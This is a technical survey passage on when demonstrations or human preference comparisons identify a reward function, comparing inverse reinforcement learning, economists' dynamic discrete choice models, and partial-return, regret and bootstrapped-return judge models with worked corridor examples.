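The researcher can estimate $\pi$ but does not observe $V$. Any bounded function $v$ of the state can replace $V$ in the formula, which then gives a reward $r_v$. With this reward, $Q = \log\pi + v$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the smoothed maximum is therefore $\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)e^{v(s)} = v(s)$. An expert with reward $r_v$ thus behaves exactly like the observed expert. Conversely, every reward that produces this behaviour has this form, with its own soft value function as $v$.

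So the compatible rewards are $\log\pi$ plus any shaping term, including $\log\pi$ itself when $v = 0$. The corridor has five unknown rewards, but the percentages supply only three independent numbers because they sum to 100 in each state. The two missing numbers are the potentials of $s_1$ and $s_2$. An expert with the shaped rewards from the earlier corridor table, which range from $-4$ to $+1$, would produce the same last column as an expert with the true reward of $-1$ per step.

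Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy leaves the same ambiguity, because its probabilities depend on the reward only through $A^*$, which shaping does not change. If the reward can also depend on the next state, it is also ambiguous up to next-state redistribution under both models.

This ambiguity is harmless for some purposes, because shaping preserves the difference in value between any two policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this to compare policies without recovering the reward, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. A researcher could therefore work out how much a doctor would gain or lose, by the doctor's own standards, from following a different treatment policy. The researcher could also predict what the doctor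 would do if a treatment became unavailable.

### The same problem in economics

Economists studied this problem first, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. A well-known example is Rust's 1987 model of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. In these models, each option comes with a random extra payoff that the decision-maker can see and the researcher cannot, and the decision-maker always picks the option that is best overall. If the extra payoffs follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the choice probabilities take the same exponential form as above.

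*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models are identical when their scales match, so the same reward gives the same values and behaviour in both. Records of states and actions therefore cannot show whether an odd choice was a lapse or had a reason the researcher couldn't see.

Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 that the log-odds between two actions equal the difference in their $Q$-values. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving the limit derived above. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved the corresponding result for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

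### Fixing one reward in advance

The usual remedy in economics is a normalisation. The researcher declares the reward of one *anchor action* in every state, and the rest follows. Suppose the researcher knows that moving toward the goal in the corridor has a reward of $-1$. In $s_1$ the entropy-regularised expert does this 42% of the time, and $\log 0.42$ is about $-0.87$. The goal has a value of zero, so

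$$V(s_1) = -1 + 0 + 0.87 = -0.13.$$

In $s_2$ the logarithm is $-0.46$, so $V(s_2) = -1 - 0.13 + 0.46 = -0.67$. The researcher now has both missing numbers and can compute the reward for going back, which is $-1.54 - 0.13 + 0.67 = -1$. This is correct, and so is the reward for staying.

But the recovered rewards are correct only if the reward assumed for the anchor is correct. Economists often set the anchor's reward to zero. If the researcher does this for "toward", the recovered rewards are 0 for toward, $-1$ for stay and $-2$ for back, which are the optimal advantages. Setting an optimal action's reward to zero in every state always recovers the optimal advantage function, because $A^*$ differs from the expected reward only by shaping with $V^*$ and is zero for an optimal action.

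The zero anchor causes no errors in the original corridor. But suppose we add a lift from $s_2$ to the goal with a reward of $-1.5$. Walking from $s_2$ gives a total reward of $-2$, so the agent should take the lift. The recovered rewards assign 0 to walking, so the agent walks instead.

An anchor also has to be an action that the expert takes reasonably often. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) relaxes this by fixing the average reward over several actions instead. For a reference policy $\mu$ and a chosen average $g(s)$, the recovered reward is

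$$r(s,a) = g(s) + Q^\mu(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,Q^\mu(s,a'),$$

where $Q^\mu$ is computed with $\log\pi - g$ as the reward. The last two terms are a policy advantage, so even here the recovered reward is an advantage plus an amount that the researcher chose for each state. The method, GenPQR, first estimates the expert's policy with an ordinary classifier and then finds $Q^\mu$ by repeated regression.

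In simulations with 2,500 trajectories, the paper compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an older method that learns partly from only the steps where the expert took the anchor action. As the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, these steps fell from about 6,400 to 800 and DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The anchor action's true reward was zero in these simulations, so they don't show how either method performs when the normalisation is wrong.

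### Rewards that depend only on the state

A researcher may instead believe that the reward depends only on the agent's state, not on its action. This rules out most shaping terms, because adding $v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ keeps the reward independent of the action only if $\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$ is the same for every action.

When transitions are deterministic, this means that any two states the agent can reach in one step from the same state must have the same $v$. From $s_1$ in the corridor, the agent can reach $s_1$, $s_2$ and the goal, so all three have the same $v$. Since $v$ is zero at the goal, it is zero at all three, and the ambiguity disappears. In a task that never ends, $v$ would be determined only up to a constant.

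Kang explains when this argument fails. Suppose an agent alternates between day states and night states. No state leads to both kinds, so $v$ can have one value for all day states and another for all night states, and the reward is ambiguous by one constant for each kind. Random transitions cause a different problem, because if one action leads to state $B$ and the other leads to $A$ or $C$ with equal probability, $v(B)$ only has to equal the average of $v(A)$ and $v(C)$.

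These conditions matter for adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to take steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. One part of the classifier's score is meant to be the reward, and another is meant to be shaping. If training succeeds perfectly and transitions are deterministic, the total score equals $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the expert's soft advantage. Kang shows that this is the same information economists already extract from choice probabilities. Splitting the score correctly into reward and shaping requires a state-only reward and states linked in the way just described.

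### Watching the expert somewhere else

The most informative addition is a second set of demonstrations under different conditions. Suppose the reward stays the same but the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Each set of demonstrations gives its own formula for the reward, with its own unknown function $v_1$ or $v_2$. The reward cancels when we subtract one formula from the other:

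$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v_1(s')] - v_2(s) + \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[v_2(s')] = \log\pi_2(a\mid s) - \log\pi_1(a\mid s).$$

This is one linear equation for each state and action, with two unknowns per state. In a task that never ends, adding suitable constants to $v_1$ and $v_2$ still satisfies the equations. The rank condition is that the solution is otherwise unique, which means there is one fewer independent equation than there are unknowns. The reward is then known up to a constant. Cao and colleagues showed that a second environment or a second discount factor can achieve this.

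The corridor shows how a change in the discount factor helps. Shaping changes the reward for stepping from $s_1$ to the goal by $v(s_1)$, and the reward for staying in $s_1$ by $(1-\gamma)v(s_1)$. Each change must be the same for both discount factors. The first condition gives $v_1(s_1) = v_2(s_1)$. Since the discount factors differ, the second then holds only if both values are zero. The same reasoning then applies to $s_2$, so the researcher recovers every reward exactly.

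Adding more experts does not help identify the reward if they all face the same environment with the same discount factor. Even if they act with different (known) temperatures, their demonstrations leave the same shaping terms undetermined. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity within a single environment, and suggest combining data from several environments.

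A second environment also does not help if actions never affect what happens next, as in a contextual bandit. Every action in a state then has the same left-hand side in the equation above, so extra actions add no information about $v_1$ and $v_2$. For example, we cannot learn from choices between replies to one prompt whether that prompt is better or worse than another.

### How many demonstrations it takes

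So far the researcher has known the expert's probabilities exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the case of finite data, with rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features, such as speed or distance from the kerb. They assume that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. The squared error in the weights (giving more importance to weights that affect behaviour more) then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. If transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the model, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. With random transitions, it remains open whether any practical algorithm can reach the best possible accuracy.

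Van der Laan and colleagues allow much more flexible rewards and construct confidence intervals for quantities such as the difference in value between two policies. Their intervals also shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the estimates of the policy and transitions improve fast enough.

Rare actions make estimation much harder, so demonstrations from a very good expert reveal little about serious mistakes. The error bound for GenPQR grows as the expert's least likely action becomes rarer, because a small error in a tiny probability causes a large error in its logarithm. At a temperature of 1, a Boltzmann-rational expert takes an action with an advantage of $-10$ about once in 22,000 visits to the state. Unlimited data would reveal how bad that action is, but a realistic dataset may not contain it.

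### When the expert does not fit the model

People are neither optimal nor exactly Boltzmann-rational. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate work out how far an expert can depart from the assumed model before the researcher draws wrong conclusions about the reward.

A researcher who assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert can infer the correct optimal policies even if the expert isn't Boltzmann-rational. Under the fitted reward, the expert's most frequent actions in each state are the best ones, so the inferred optimal policies are correct exactly when those actions really are the best, however the expert chooses among the others. But Skalse and Abate prove that the researcher can get the whole ranking of policies right only if the expert really is Boltzmann-rational, and that the researcher can then be wrong only about the temperature, which rescales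 the reward.

Confusing an entropy-regularised expert with a Boltzmann-rational one can give the wrong optimal policy. Suppose a junction has an exit on the left with a reward of 0.5, and a corridor on the right leading to a room with three exits, each with a reward of 0. There is no discounting and no other reward, so going left is optimal. At a temperature of 1, an entropy-regularised expert values the room at $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ because it offers a choice of exits, and goes right 65% of the time. A researcher who assumes that the expert is Boltzmann-rational will infer from this that going right is better.

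Skalse and Abate also show that any error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a wrong optimal policy for some true reward, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. Their corresponding result for wrong transition probabilities has no such exception. Suppose an expert can choose a reward of 1 now or 2 in two steps. With a discount factor of 0.6, the later reward is worth only 0.72, so the expert usually takes the 1. A researcher who assumes a factor of 0.99 will infer that the later reward is small, and a patient agent trained on the inferred reward will pass up the 2. How much this matters depends on the size of the error. If the expert's factor were 0.98, the researcher would misjudge which option is better only if the later reward were between about 1.02 and 1.04.

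The researcher cannot detect any of this from a good fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that every policy that gives each action some probability is exactly optimal for some reward under entropy regularisation, whatever produced the policy. Demonstrations from a second environment provide a check. With three or more actions per state, the equations that combine the two sets of demonstrations outnumber the unknowns. If they have no solution, either the model of the expert is wrong or the expert's reward has changed.

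## What comparisons between behaviours can reveal about a reward

Demonstrations by a noisy expert determine the reward only up to shaping, because the expert plans ahead and each choice depends on both the immediate reward and later ones. Under the partial-return model, a judge comparing two segments counts only the rewards within each segment, so the right pair of segments can isolate the reward for a single step.

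### Why noisy answers are informative

Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who compares every pair of segments that the environment can produce, whatever their lengths, and answers by the logistic rule. When the judge compares a single step with an empty segment, which has a score of zero, the log-odds of choosing the step equal its reward. In the corridor, where every step gives $-1$, the judge chooses the step 27% of the time, compared with 73% if every step gave $+1$. Comparing every possible step with an empty segment therefore determines the reward of every transition that can occur, leaving no ambiguity from shaping or redistribution.

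This assumes that the developer knows the judge's temperature. A judge with twice the temperature and twice the rewards would give the same answers, so without knowing the temperature, the developer can't determine the scale of the reward. The developer doesn't need the scale to find an optimal policy.

The judge reveals less when comparing only never-ending trajectories that begin in a starting state. These comparisons depend only on total returns, and shaping changes the total return by $-\Phi(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, this change cancels when two trajectories are compared. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons determine the reward up to such shaping and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. Neither affects the best behaviour in the environment where the judge made the comparisons.

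### A risky choice

A judge who never makes mistakes is less informative than one who sometimes does. Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble that wins half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if a win is worth 11, and $-0.5$ if a win is worth 9, so the agent should gamble only in the first case. In both cases, an error-free partial-return judge prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, so no number of answers will show which action is better.

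Skalse and colleagues put bounds on this problem for segments of any length. Error-free comparisons never determine the scale of the reward. In some environments, they also can't rule out any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and keeps zero at zero, such as changing the 11 to a 9. Error-free comparisons of segments are not always enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment, although most of the other kinds of data in the paper are.

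The judge's errors solve the problem because their frequency depends on the difference in reward. At a temperature of 10, the logistic judge prefers the safe outcome to the loss 73% of the time. It prefers the win to the safe outcome 75% of the time if a win is worth 11, and 71% if it is worth 9. The agent should therefore gamble exactly when the judge prefers the win to the safe outcome more often than it prefers the safe outcome to the loss. This test works even if the developer doesn't know the temperature.

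This requires the judge to make enough errors to count them. At a temperature of 1, the judge would choose the safe outcome over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. The theorem covers this case because it assumes unlimited data, but a real dataset would probably contain no such errors.

Another solution is to ask about *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. A judge who chooses between the safe outcome and a coin toss between the win and the loss answers the developer's question even if the judge makes no errors. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories determine the reward up to positive scaling and the ambiguity that noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave. This is a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that choices between lotteries determine a person's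 utilities up to scale and a constant.

Longer segments can sometimes distinguish between the candidate rewards too. If the agent could gamble repeatedly, a segment with one win and one loss would have an undiscounted total of $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the reward. Comparing this segment with two safe steps would show which reward is correct.

### When the amount of noise varies

Choice frequencies reveal the size of a reward difference only if the developer knows how the noise in people's choices is distributed. If people split 60–40 between two chatbot replies, the logistic rule implies that the rewards differ by about 0.4. The same split could also come from a much larger difference in average reward if people disagree strongly about one of the replies.

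Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that estimate both a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each reply. The probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi_N\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi_N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to all the means changes nothing, as with the logistic rule. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number changes nothing either. Means that are 1 apart with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 76%, and so do means that are 2 apart with standard deviations of 2.

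Fang and colleagues remove this ambiguity by also labelling individual replies as above or below two fixed quality thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply's quality is normally distributed, with an 84% chance of exceeding 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding 1. The mean must be 1, because half the distribution lies above it. The standard deviation must also be 1, because 84% of a normal distribution lies above the point one standard deviation below the mean. The zero point and the unit now come from the thresholds, not from the comparisons. Fang and colleagues generated their threshold labels with other reward models and with language models acting as judges, so the result can inherit those models' errors.

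### What the regret model identifies

A judge who follows the regret model can settle the risky choice without errors or lotteries. Regret depends on the decision and not on its outcome, so winning and losing the gamble have the same regret. If a win is worth 11, the judge prefers even the clip in which the agent loses 10 to the clip in which it plays safe. If a win is worth 9, the judge prefers the safe clip to both. (Change in expected return, which gives credit for a lucky outcome, fails here in the same way as partial return.)

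Knox and colleagues prove that this works in general. They assume that a judge compares every pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often, and that the developer knows the transition probabilities and searches for a reward and a discount factor that fit the judge's answers.

1. The true reward and discount factor reproduce the judge's choice frequencies exactly, so any best-fitting pair must do so too.
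2. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal. The segments with zero regret are therefore the ones that no other segment beats more than half the time.
3. The true pair and the fitted pair imply the same frequencies, so they have the same unbeaten segments. These segments contain every optimal action in every state and no others, so the two pairs have the same optimal policies.

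The proof requires only that the judge choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when the regrets are equal. The result therefore covers both noisy and error-free judges, and the proof doesn't use the logistic rule.

This conclusion concerns only the optimal policies. An error-free judge reveals how segments rank by regret, but the ranking may give little information about the size of a mistake. A logistic judge with a known temperature reveals the whole optimal advantage function $A^*$, because the choice frequencies give all the differences between advantages and the highest advantage is zero. But even the exact $A^*$ determines the reward only up to shaping and next-state redistribution, as with a Boltzmann-rational expert. A partial-return judge who compares segments of every length removes both ambiguities. If both judges give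 ideal data, the partial-return judge therefore reveals more about the reward, which matters if the agent will later work in a different environment.

### Three ways for partial return to fail

Knox and colleagues show that the partial-return model lacks the guarantee that they prove for regret. The risky choice is one of their counterexamples for error-free judges, and another involves no chance. In a version with simpler numbers, an agent can leave a building through a window, for a reward of −10, or down two flights of stairs. The stairs are better if the reward for each flight is −4, and the window is better if it is −6. An error-free judge who compares single steps prefers a flight of stairs to the window in both cases. Comparing both flights together with the window would show which route is better, but for any fixed segment length, Knox and colleagues describe how to build a staircase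 too long to fit in one segment.

Their other two failures also occur when judges are noisy. One is the undetectable constant from the corridor, which can change the best behaviour in tasks of variable length. Comparisons cannot detect it even with discounting, because adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the totals of two $n$-step segments by the same amount, $c(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1})$. If all trajectories from a given state have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to the return of every policy and does no harm. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason researchers so often make all episodes in a task equally long.

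Comparisons between segments of unequal length reveal the constant. In the corridor, a partial-return judge compares the single step from $s_1$ to the goal with the two steps from $s_2$ to the goal. The judge prefers the shorter segment 73% of the time if the reward is $-1$ per step, and 27% of the time if it is $+1$ per step. Padding has the same effect when a segment reaches the goal early and the developer fills the remaining time with steps whose reward is fixed at zero, because the constant then applies to fewer steps in that segment than in one that never reaches the goal.

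A learner that computes regret from each candidate reward doesn't need any of this, because if adding a constant to the reward changes the optimal actions, it also changes which segments have zero regret.

The remaining failure occurs when every segment is a single step. Discounting starts with the second step, so the discount factor does not affect the partial return. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in two steps, the agent should wait only if $2\gamma^2 > 1$, which means a discount factor above about 0.71. The judge's one-step comparisons can show that one reward is twice the other, but they contain no information about the discount factor.

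Under the regret model, a single step is enough. With a discount factor of 0.6, the delayed reward is worth 0.72, so waiting has a regret of 0.28 and the judge tends to prefer the clip in which the agent takes the immediate reward of 1. The developer may still not recover the true discount factor, because other combinations of reward and discount factor can have the same optimal policies. Not knowing the discount factor does no harm in language-model training if each reply is a one-step decision.

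### Why the two sets of theorems agree

Skalse and colleagues prove that partial-return comparisons can reveal the whole reward. Knox and colleagues make different assumptions and prove that these comparisons can fail to reveal even the best policy, so the two results don't contradict each other.

| | Skalse and colleagues | Knox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the two segments | Any, including zero | Equal |
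| Discount factor | Known, below 1 | Unknown, may equal 1 |
| Question asked | Which changes to the reward leave the data the same? | Does every best-fitting reward have the true optimal policies? |
| Noisy partial return | Reveals the reward of every possible transition | Can fail in tasks of variable length and with one-step segments |
| Error-free partial return | Can be too ambiguous to find an optimal policy | Can fail |

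The two papers agree fully in the last row. The row above differs because freely choosing the segments' length reveals the constant, and a known discount factor doesn't have to be inferred. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when the segments have a minimum or maximum length, and the counterexamples in the other paper partly answer this question.

Knox and colleagues attribute the difference to Skalse and colleagues changing the problem to one of comparing lotteries, but this describes only one of the theorems. The results for noisy judges use ordinary pairs of segments and get their information from the judges' errors.

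The assumptions of Knox and colleagues are usually more realistic for a developer, since few experiments ask people whether a clip is better than no clip. But the ambiguity depends as much on which pairs people compare as on the preference model. A developer who suspects that people judge segments by partial return can reduce the ambiguity by showing them segments of different lengths.

### When the judge is wrong about the environment

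The proof for the regret model assumes that the judge's advantages are the true ones. Marklund and Van Roy showed with the treasure example that false beliefs can mislead the learner, and they add that AI systems are most useful where people cannot work out the best decision themselves.

Adding a locked door to $s_2$ in the corridor gives a numerical example of the problem. The judge believes the door leads straight to the goal, but an agent that pushes it stays in $s_2$. The judge therefore thinks both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are one step from the goal and gives both a value of $-1$.

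| Step shown | True reward | Advantage, as the judge sees it | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_2$, toward, lands in $s_1$ | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| $s_2$, push door, stays in $s_2$ | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| $s_2$, stay | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| $s_1$, toward, reaches goal | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A judge who follows the regret model prefers pushing the door to walking 73% of the time. The door is locked, and the learner is built with this fact and the assumption that the judge knows it too. Only a reward with no penalty for pushing a locked door can then explain the judge's answers, so the agent pushes the door forever.

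Marklund and Van Roy show that this pattern is general. The learner finds a reward whose optimal advantages in the real environment equal those the judge computed for an imaginary one. The resulting policy is optimal in the imaginary environment, so the agent repeats the judge's mistakes about how to reach the goal even if it has a perfect map.

The bootstrapped-return model avoids this because its score has a separate term, $V(s_{\text{end}})$, for the judge's beliefs. The learner estimates both $r$ and $V$ from the comparisons, discards $V$, and plans with $r$ and its own map.

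In the example, the learner can compare pushing the door with an empty segment that stays in $s_2$. Both end in $s_2$, so $V(s_2)$ cancels. The scores are $-2$ and $-1$, so the judge prefers pushing the door 27% of the time, and the learner infers a reward of $-1$ for pushing it. The false belief makes the value of $s_2$ too high, but this does no damage. An agent that knows the door is locked has no reason to push it and will walk to the goal.

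### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy derive the model from two axioms. The first is that there is a reward function for which the judge, comparing lotteries over endless trajectories, prefers the one with the higher expected discounted return as the discount factor approaches 1. In effect, the judge prefers the lottery with the higher long-run average reward and uses differences in reward along the way to break ties.

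The second axiom connects these preferences to segments. The judge imagines that each segment continues under some fixed policy and transition probabilities, both of which can be wrong. The judge then prefers one segment to another exactly when its imagined full trajectory is better. Marklund and Van Roy also require that the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on where the imagined continuation begins.

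The *Alignment Theorem* shows that, under these axioms, there is a reward $r$ and a value function $V$ whose bootstrapped returns reproduce the judge's preferences between segments. It also shows that, for every such pair, $r$ correctly expresses the judge's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories.

For the first conclusion, let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that the judge expects in the long run. The total reward of an endless trajectory may be infinite, but subtracting $\bar r$ at every step makes the expected total finite. It splits into the part inside the segment and the part that follows:

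$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\big] + V(s_T).$$

This is a bootstrapped return with $r - \bar r$ as the reward.

The second conclusion requires that no very different reward fits equally well. Suppose two pairs, $(r,V)$ and $(r',V')$, both reproduce the judge's preferences. For segments that end in the same state, the values cancel, so the same steps must have the highest and lowest rewards under $r$ and $r'$. We can rescale both functions so that these steps get 1 and 0. If $r$ then gives another step 0.7 and $r'$ gives it 0.5, we can compare a long segment that repeats this step with an equally long segment of 60% best steps and 40% worst steps. The repeated step scores higher than the mixture under $r$ but lower under $r'$, so the two rewards cannot both match the judge. They can therefore differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

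The mixture serves as a lottery, so the theorem does not require errors. However, the proof uses sequences of arbitrary states and actions, of any length, including sequences that the environment could never produce.

Marklund and Van Roy also tested the method in a simulation with short, possible segments and logistic choices. Two simulated judges wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both judges. It had only 25 rewards and 25 values to estimate, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Multiplying the judge's values by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably. Showing the judge only pairs of segments that ended in the same state sped it up, because the values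 then cancelled.

### What happens when the learner assumes the wrong model

A developer can't be sure which model a judge follows, so Marklund and Van Roy compare all nine combinations of judge and learner. The table shows whether they conclude, for each combination, that unlimited comparisons lead to a reward that matches the judge's goals.

| Judge follows | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes summed advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
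|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summed advantage | Only if the judge's beliefs are correct | Only if the judge's beliefs are correct | Only if the judge's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped-return learner does at least as well as the others in every row. The learner can set $V$ to zero if the judge follows partial return or summed advantages, and in the second case it can use the advantages as the reward. The "yes" entries assume suitable data, so the failures that Knox and colleagues found with equal-length segments still apply to the top left entry.

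The top row also gives a reason not to learn with the regret model, since its identifiability doesn't protect against errors when the judge doesn't follow that model. In Marklund and Van Roy's example, an agent in a good state can stay there for a tiny negative reward or move to a bad state for a reward of zero. Every step in the bad state then gives a reward of −1. A judge who compares single steps by partial return prefers the move because its immediate reward is higher. A learner that treats this preference as a comparison of advantages infers that moving is the better decision and sends the agent to the bad state.

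In the bottom row, the partial-return learner goes wrong because it counts the judge's expectations as part of the step's reward. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and another 0.5, but the clips mostly show the first leading to a state the judge values at 1 and the second to a state valued at $-1$. The scores are then 1 and $-0.5$, so the judge prefers the first action 82% of the time and the learner gives it the higher reward. A different selection of clips could reverse this result.

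### Limits of the bootstrapped-return model

The middle row of the table shows that the model doesn't solve the problem of mistaken beliefs for every judge. If a judge scores pushing the locked door by its advantage, the score doesn't reveal the true penalty for pushing it, and no choice of $V$ can recover it. Separating goals from beliefs works only if the judge's score has the form of a reward plus an expectation.

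It also depends on the pairs. In a deterministic environment without discounting, replace $r(s,a)$ with $r(s,a) + \phi(s) - \phi(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state, and replace $V$ with $V + \phi$. The terms in between cancel, as in the shaping theorem, and the new score of a segment is

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}}) + \phi(s_{\text{start}}).$$

If the two segments in each pair start in the same state, the extra term cancels and the learner cannot tell the two rewards apart. A wrong $\phi$ could then put the judge's false beliefs back into the reward. Ruling this out requires pairs with different starting states, but developers often compare alternatives from the same starting point, such as replies to one prompt.

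The judge's beliefs also affect the constant, because the reward in the proof is $r - \bar r$ and $\bar r$ depends on what the judge expects to happen. If the judge expects an average reward of 2 per step, the learned rewards can be 2 too low. This doesn't matter in an endless task, but if the task can end, the agent may then have a reason to end it early. Learning a reward for the final state, as for any other state, avoids this problem, while fixing that reward at zero does not.

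Marklund and Van Roy require long-run behaviour not to depend on where the continuation starts, so their theorem does not cover judges who think that one early mistake can trap the agent in a worse future forever. They also treat the judge's beliefs as fixed. A person who watches the agent push the door and stay where it is would probably stop believing that the door is open, and Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling such updates as an extension. Finally, the reward has to depend on what the judge can see. If the agent's clips hide part of what happened, the judge may reward the agent for looking successful.

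### Judges with more than one goal

Every model so far assumes that the judge can put any two segments on a single scale. But a person comparing a faster drive with a safer one may be unwilling to choose. Developers commonly discard such pairs. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep them and let the judge give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

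Let $\delta_i$ be the first trajectory's lead on objective $i$, and $\bar\delta$ the average lead. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$ |
| Second is better | $-\tfrac12\sum_i \delta_i$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\kappa\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2} + \beta$ |

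The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and $\kappa$ sets how sensitive the judge is to conflict between objectives. Total utility is the sum over all the objectives. Drago and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied comparisons, the answers determine the total utility of every trajectory. (They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that all trajectories have the same length. Their condition on variety excludes a feature with the same value at every step, so the undetectable constant cannot arise.)

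The separate objectives are much harder to recover, because the scores depend only on the sum of the leads and their spread around the average. With two objectives, a lead of 3 on speed and $-1$ on safety gives the same answers as a lead of $-1$ on speed and 3 on safety, so the developer can't tell which objective is which. Leads of 3 and $-1$ also give the same answers as leads of 2 and 0 with twice the $\kappa$, so the developer can't tell how strongly the objectives conflict.

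With three objectives, leads of $(2,-1,-1)$ and roughly $(1.7,-1.7,0)$ have the same sum and the same spread. More generally, we can rotate the three objectives by any angle around the direction in which all of them increase equally without changing any answer, so infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well.

None of this matters to a developer who only wants to maximise the total, but one who wants a different trade-off has fewer guarantees. With two objectives, a policy that is optimal for some weighting of the learned objectives is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones, as long as the assumed $\kappa$ is at least as large as the true one. But the weightings may differ. If the assumed $\kappa$ is twice the true value, giving one learned objective double the weight of the other produces a true weighting of only 1.4 to 1, and the developer may end up favouring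 speed when they meant to favour safety. With three objectives, policies for very unequal weightings are only approximately *Pareto optimal*, so another policy might improve on all the objectives, but only by a limited amount. With more than three, the guarantee covers only weightings that are close to equal.

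## Proofs about using the exact advantage as a reward

Suppose a judge follows the regret model and answers enough questions for the developer to learn the optimal advantage $A^*$ exactly, with no offset. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent that uses $A^*$ as its reward still learns to behave optimally, even though summing $A^*$ over time seems to double count the long-run consequences of an action, which each value already includes.

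### The zero-maximum theorem

The theorem covers any reward $\tilde r(s,a)$ whose maximum over actions is zero in every state. The optimal policies are then exactly those that always take an action with zero reward.

The proof is short. No reward is positive, so no return can be positive, and $V^*_{\tilde r}(s) \le 0$. Every state also has an action with a reward of zero, and an agent that always takes such actions has a return of zero, so $V^*_{\tilde r}(s) \ge 0$. The optimal value is therefore zero everywhere, which gives

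$$Q^*_{\tilde r}(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{\tilde r}(s')\big] = \tilde r(s,a).$$

The action with the highest immediate reward is thus also the best one in the long run.

The optimal advantage meets the theorem's condition because it is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. Using $A^*$ as the reward therefore preserves the set of optimal policies. In the corridor, walking straight to the goal now gives a total reward of 0, and no other path gives more. Double counting does no harm because the agent receives a negative reward for each mistake only once, when it makes it. Going back from $s_1$ gives an immediate reward of $-2$, and each of the two steps from there to the goal gives 0.

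For undiscounted tasks, the proof needs one more condition, because a policy that takes only actions with the highest $Q^*$ is not always optimal. Suppose an agent can stay in a state for a reward of 0, or leave for a reward of 1 and end the episode. Since the agent can always leave later, staying and leaving both have a $Q^*$ of 1 and an advantage of zero. An agent trained on $A^*$ may then stay forever and never receive the reward of 1. Any negative reward for staying removes the problem. Discounting does too, since with a discount factor of 0.99, staying has an advantage of $-0.01$.

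### The advantage as a shaped reward

The theorem concerns only the optimal policies, but the definition of $A^*$ leads to a stronger result:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)\big].$$

The last two terms are the shaping bonus with $V^*$ as the potential, so $A^*$ is the expected shaped reward. By the shaping theorem, every policy $\pi$ then has the value

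$$V^\pi_{A^*}(s) = V^\pi(s) - V^*(s),$$

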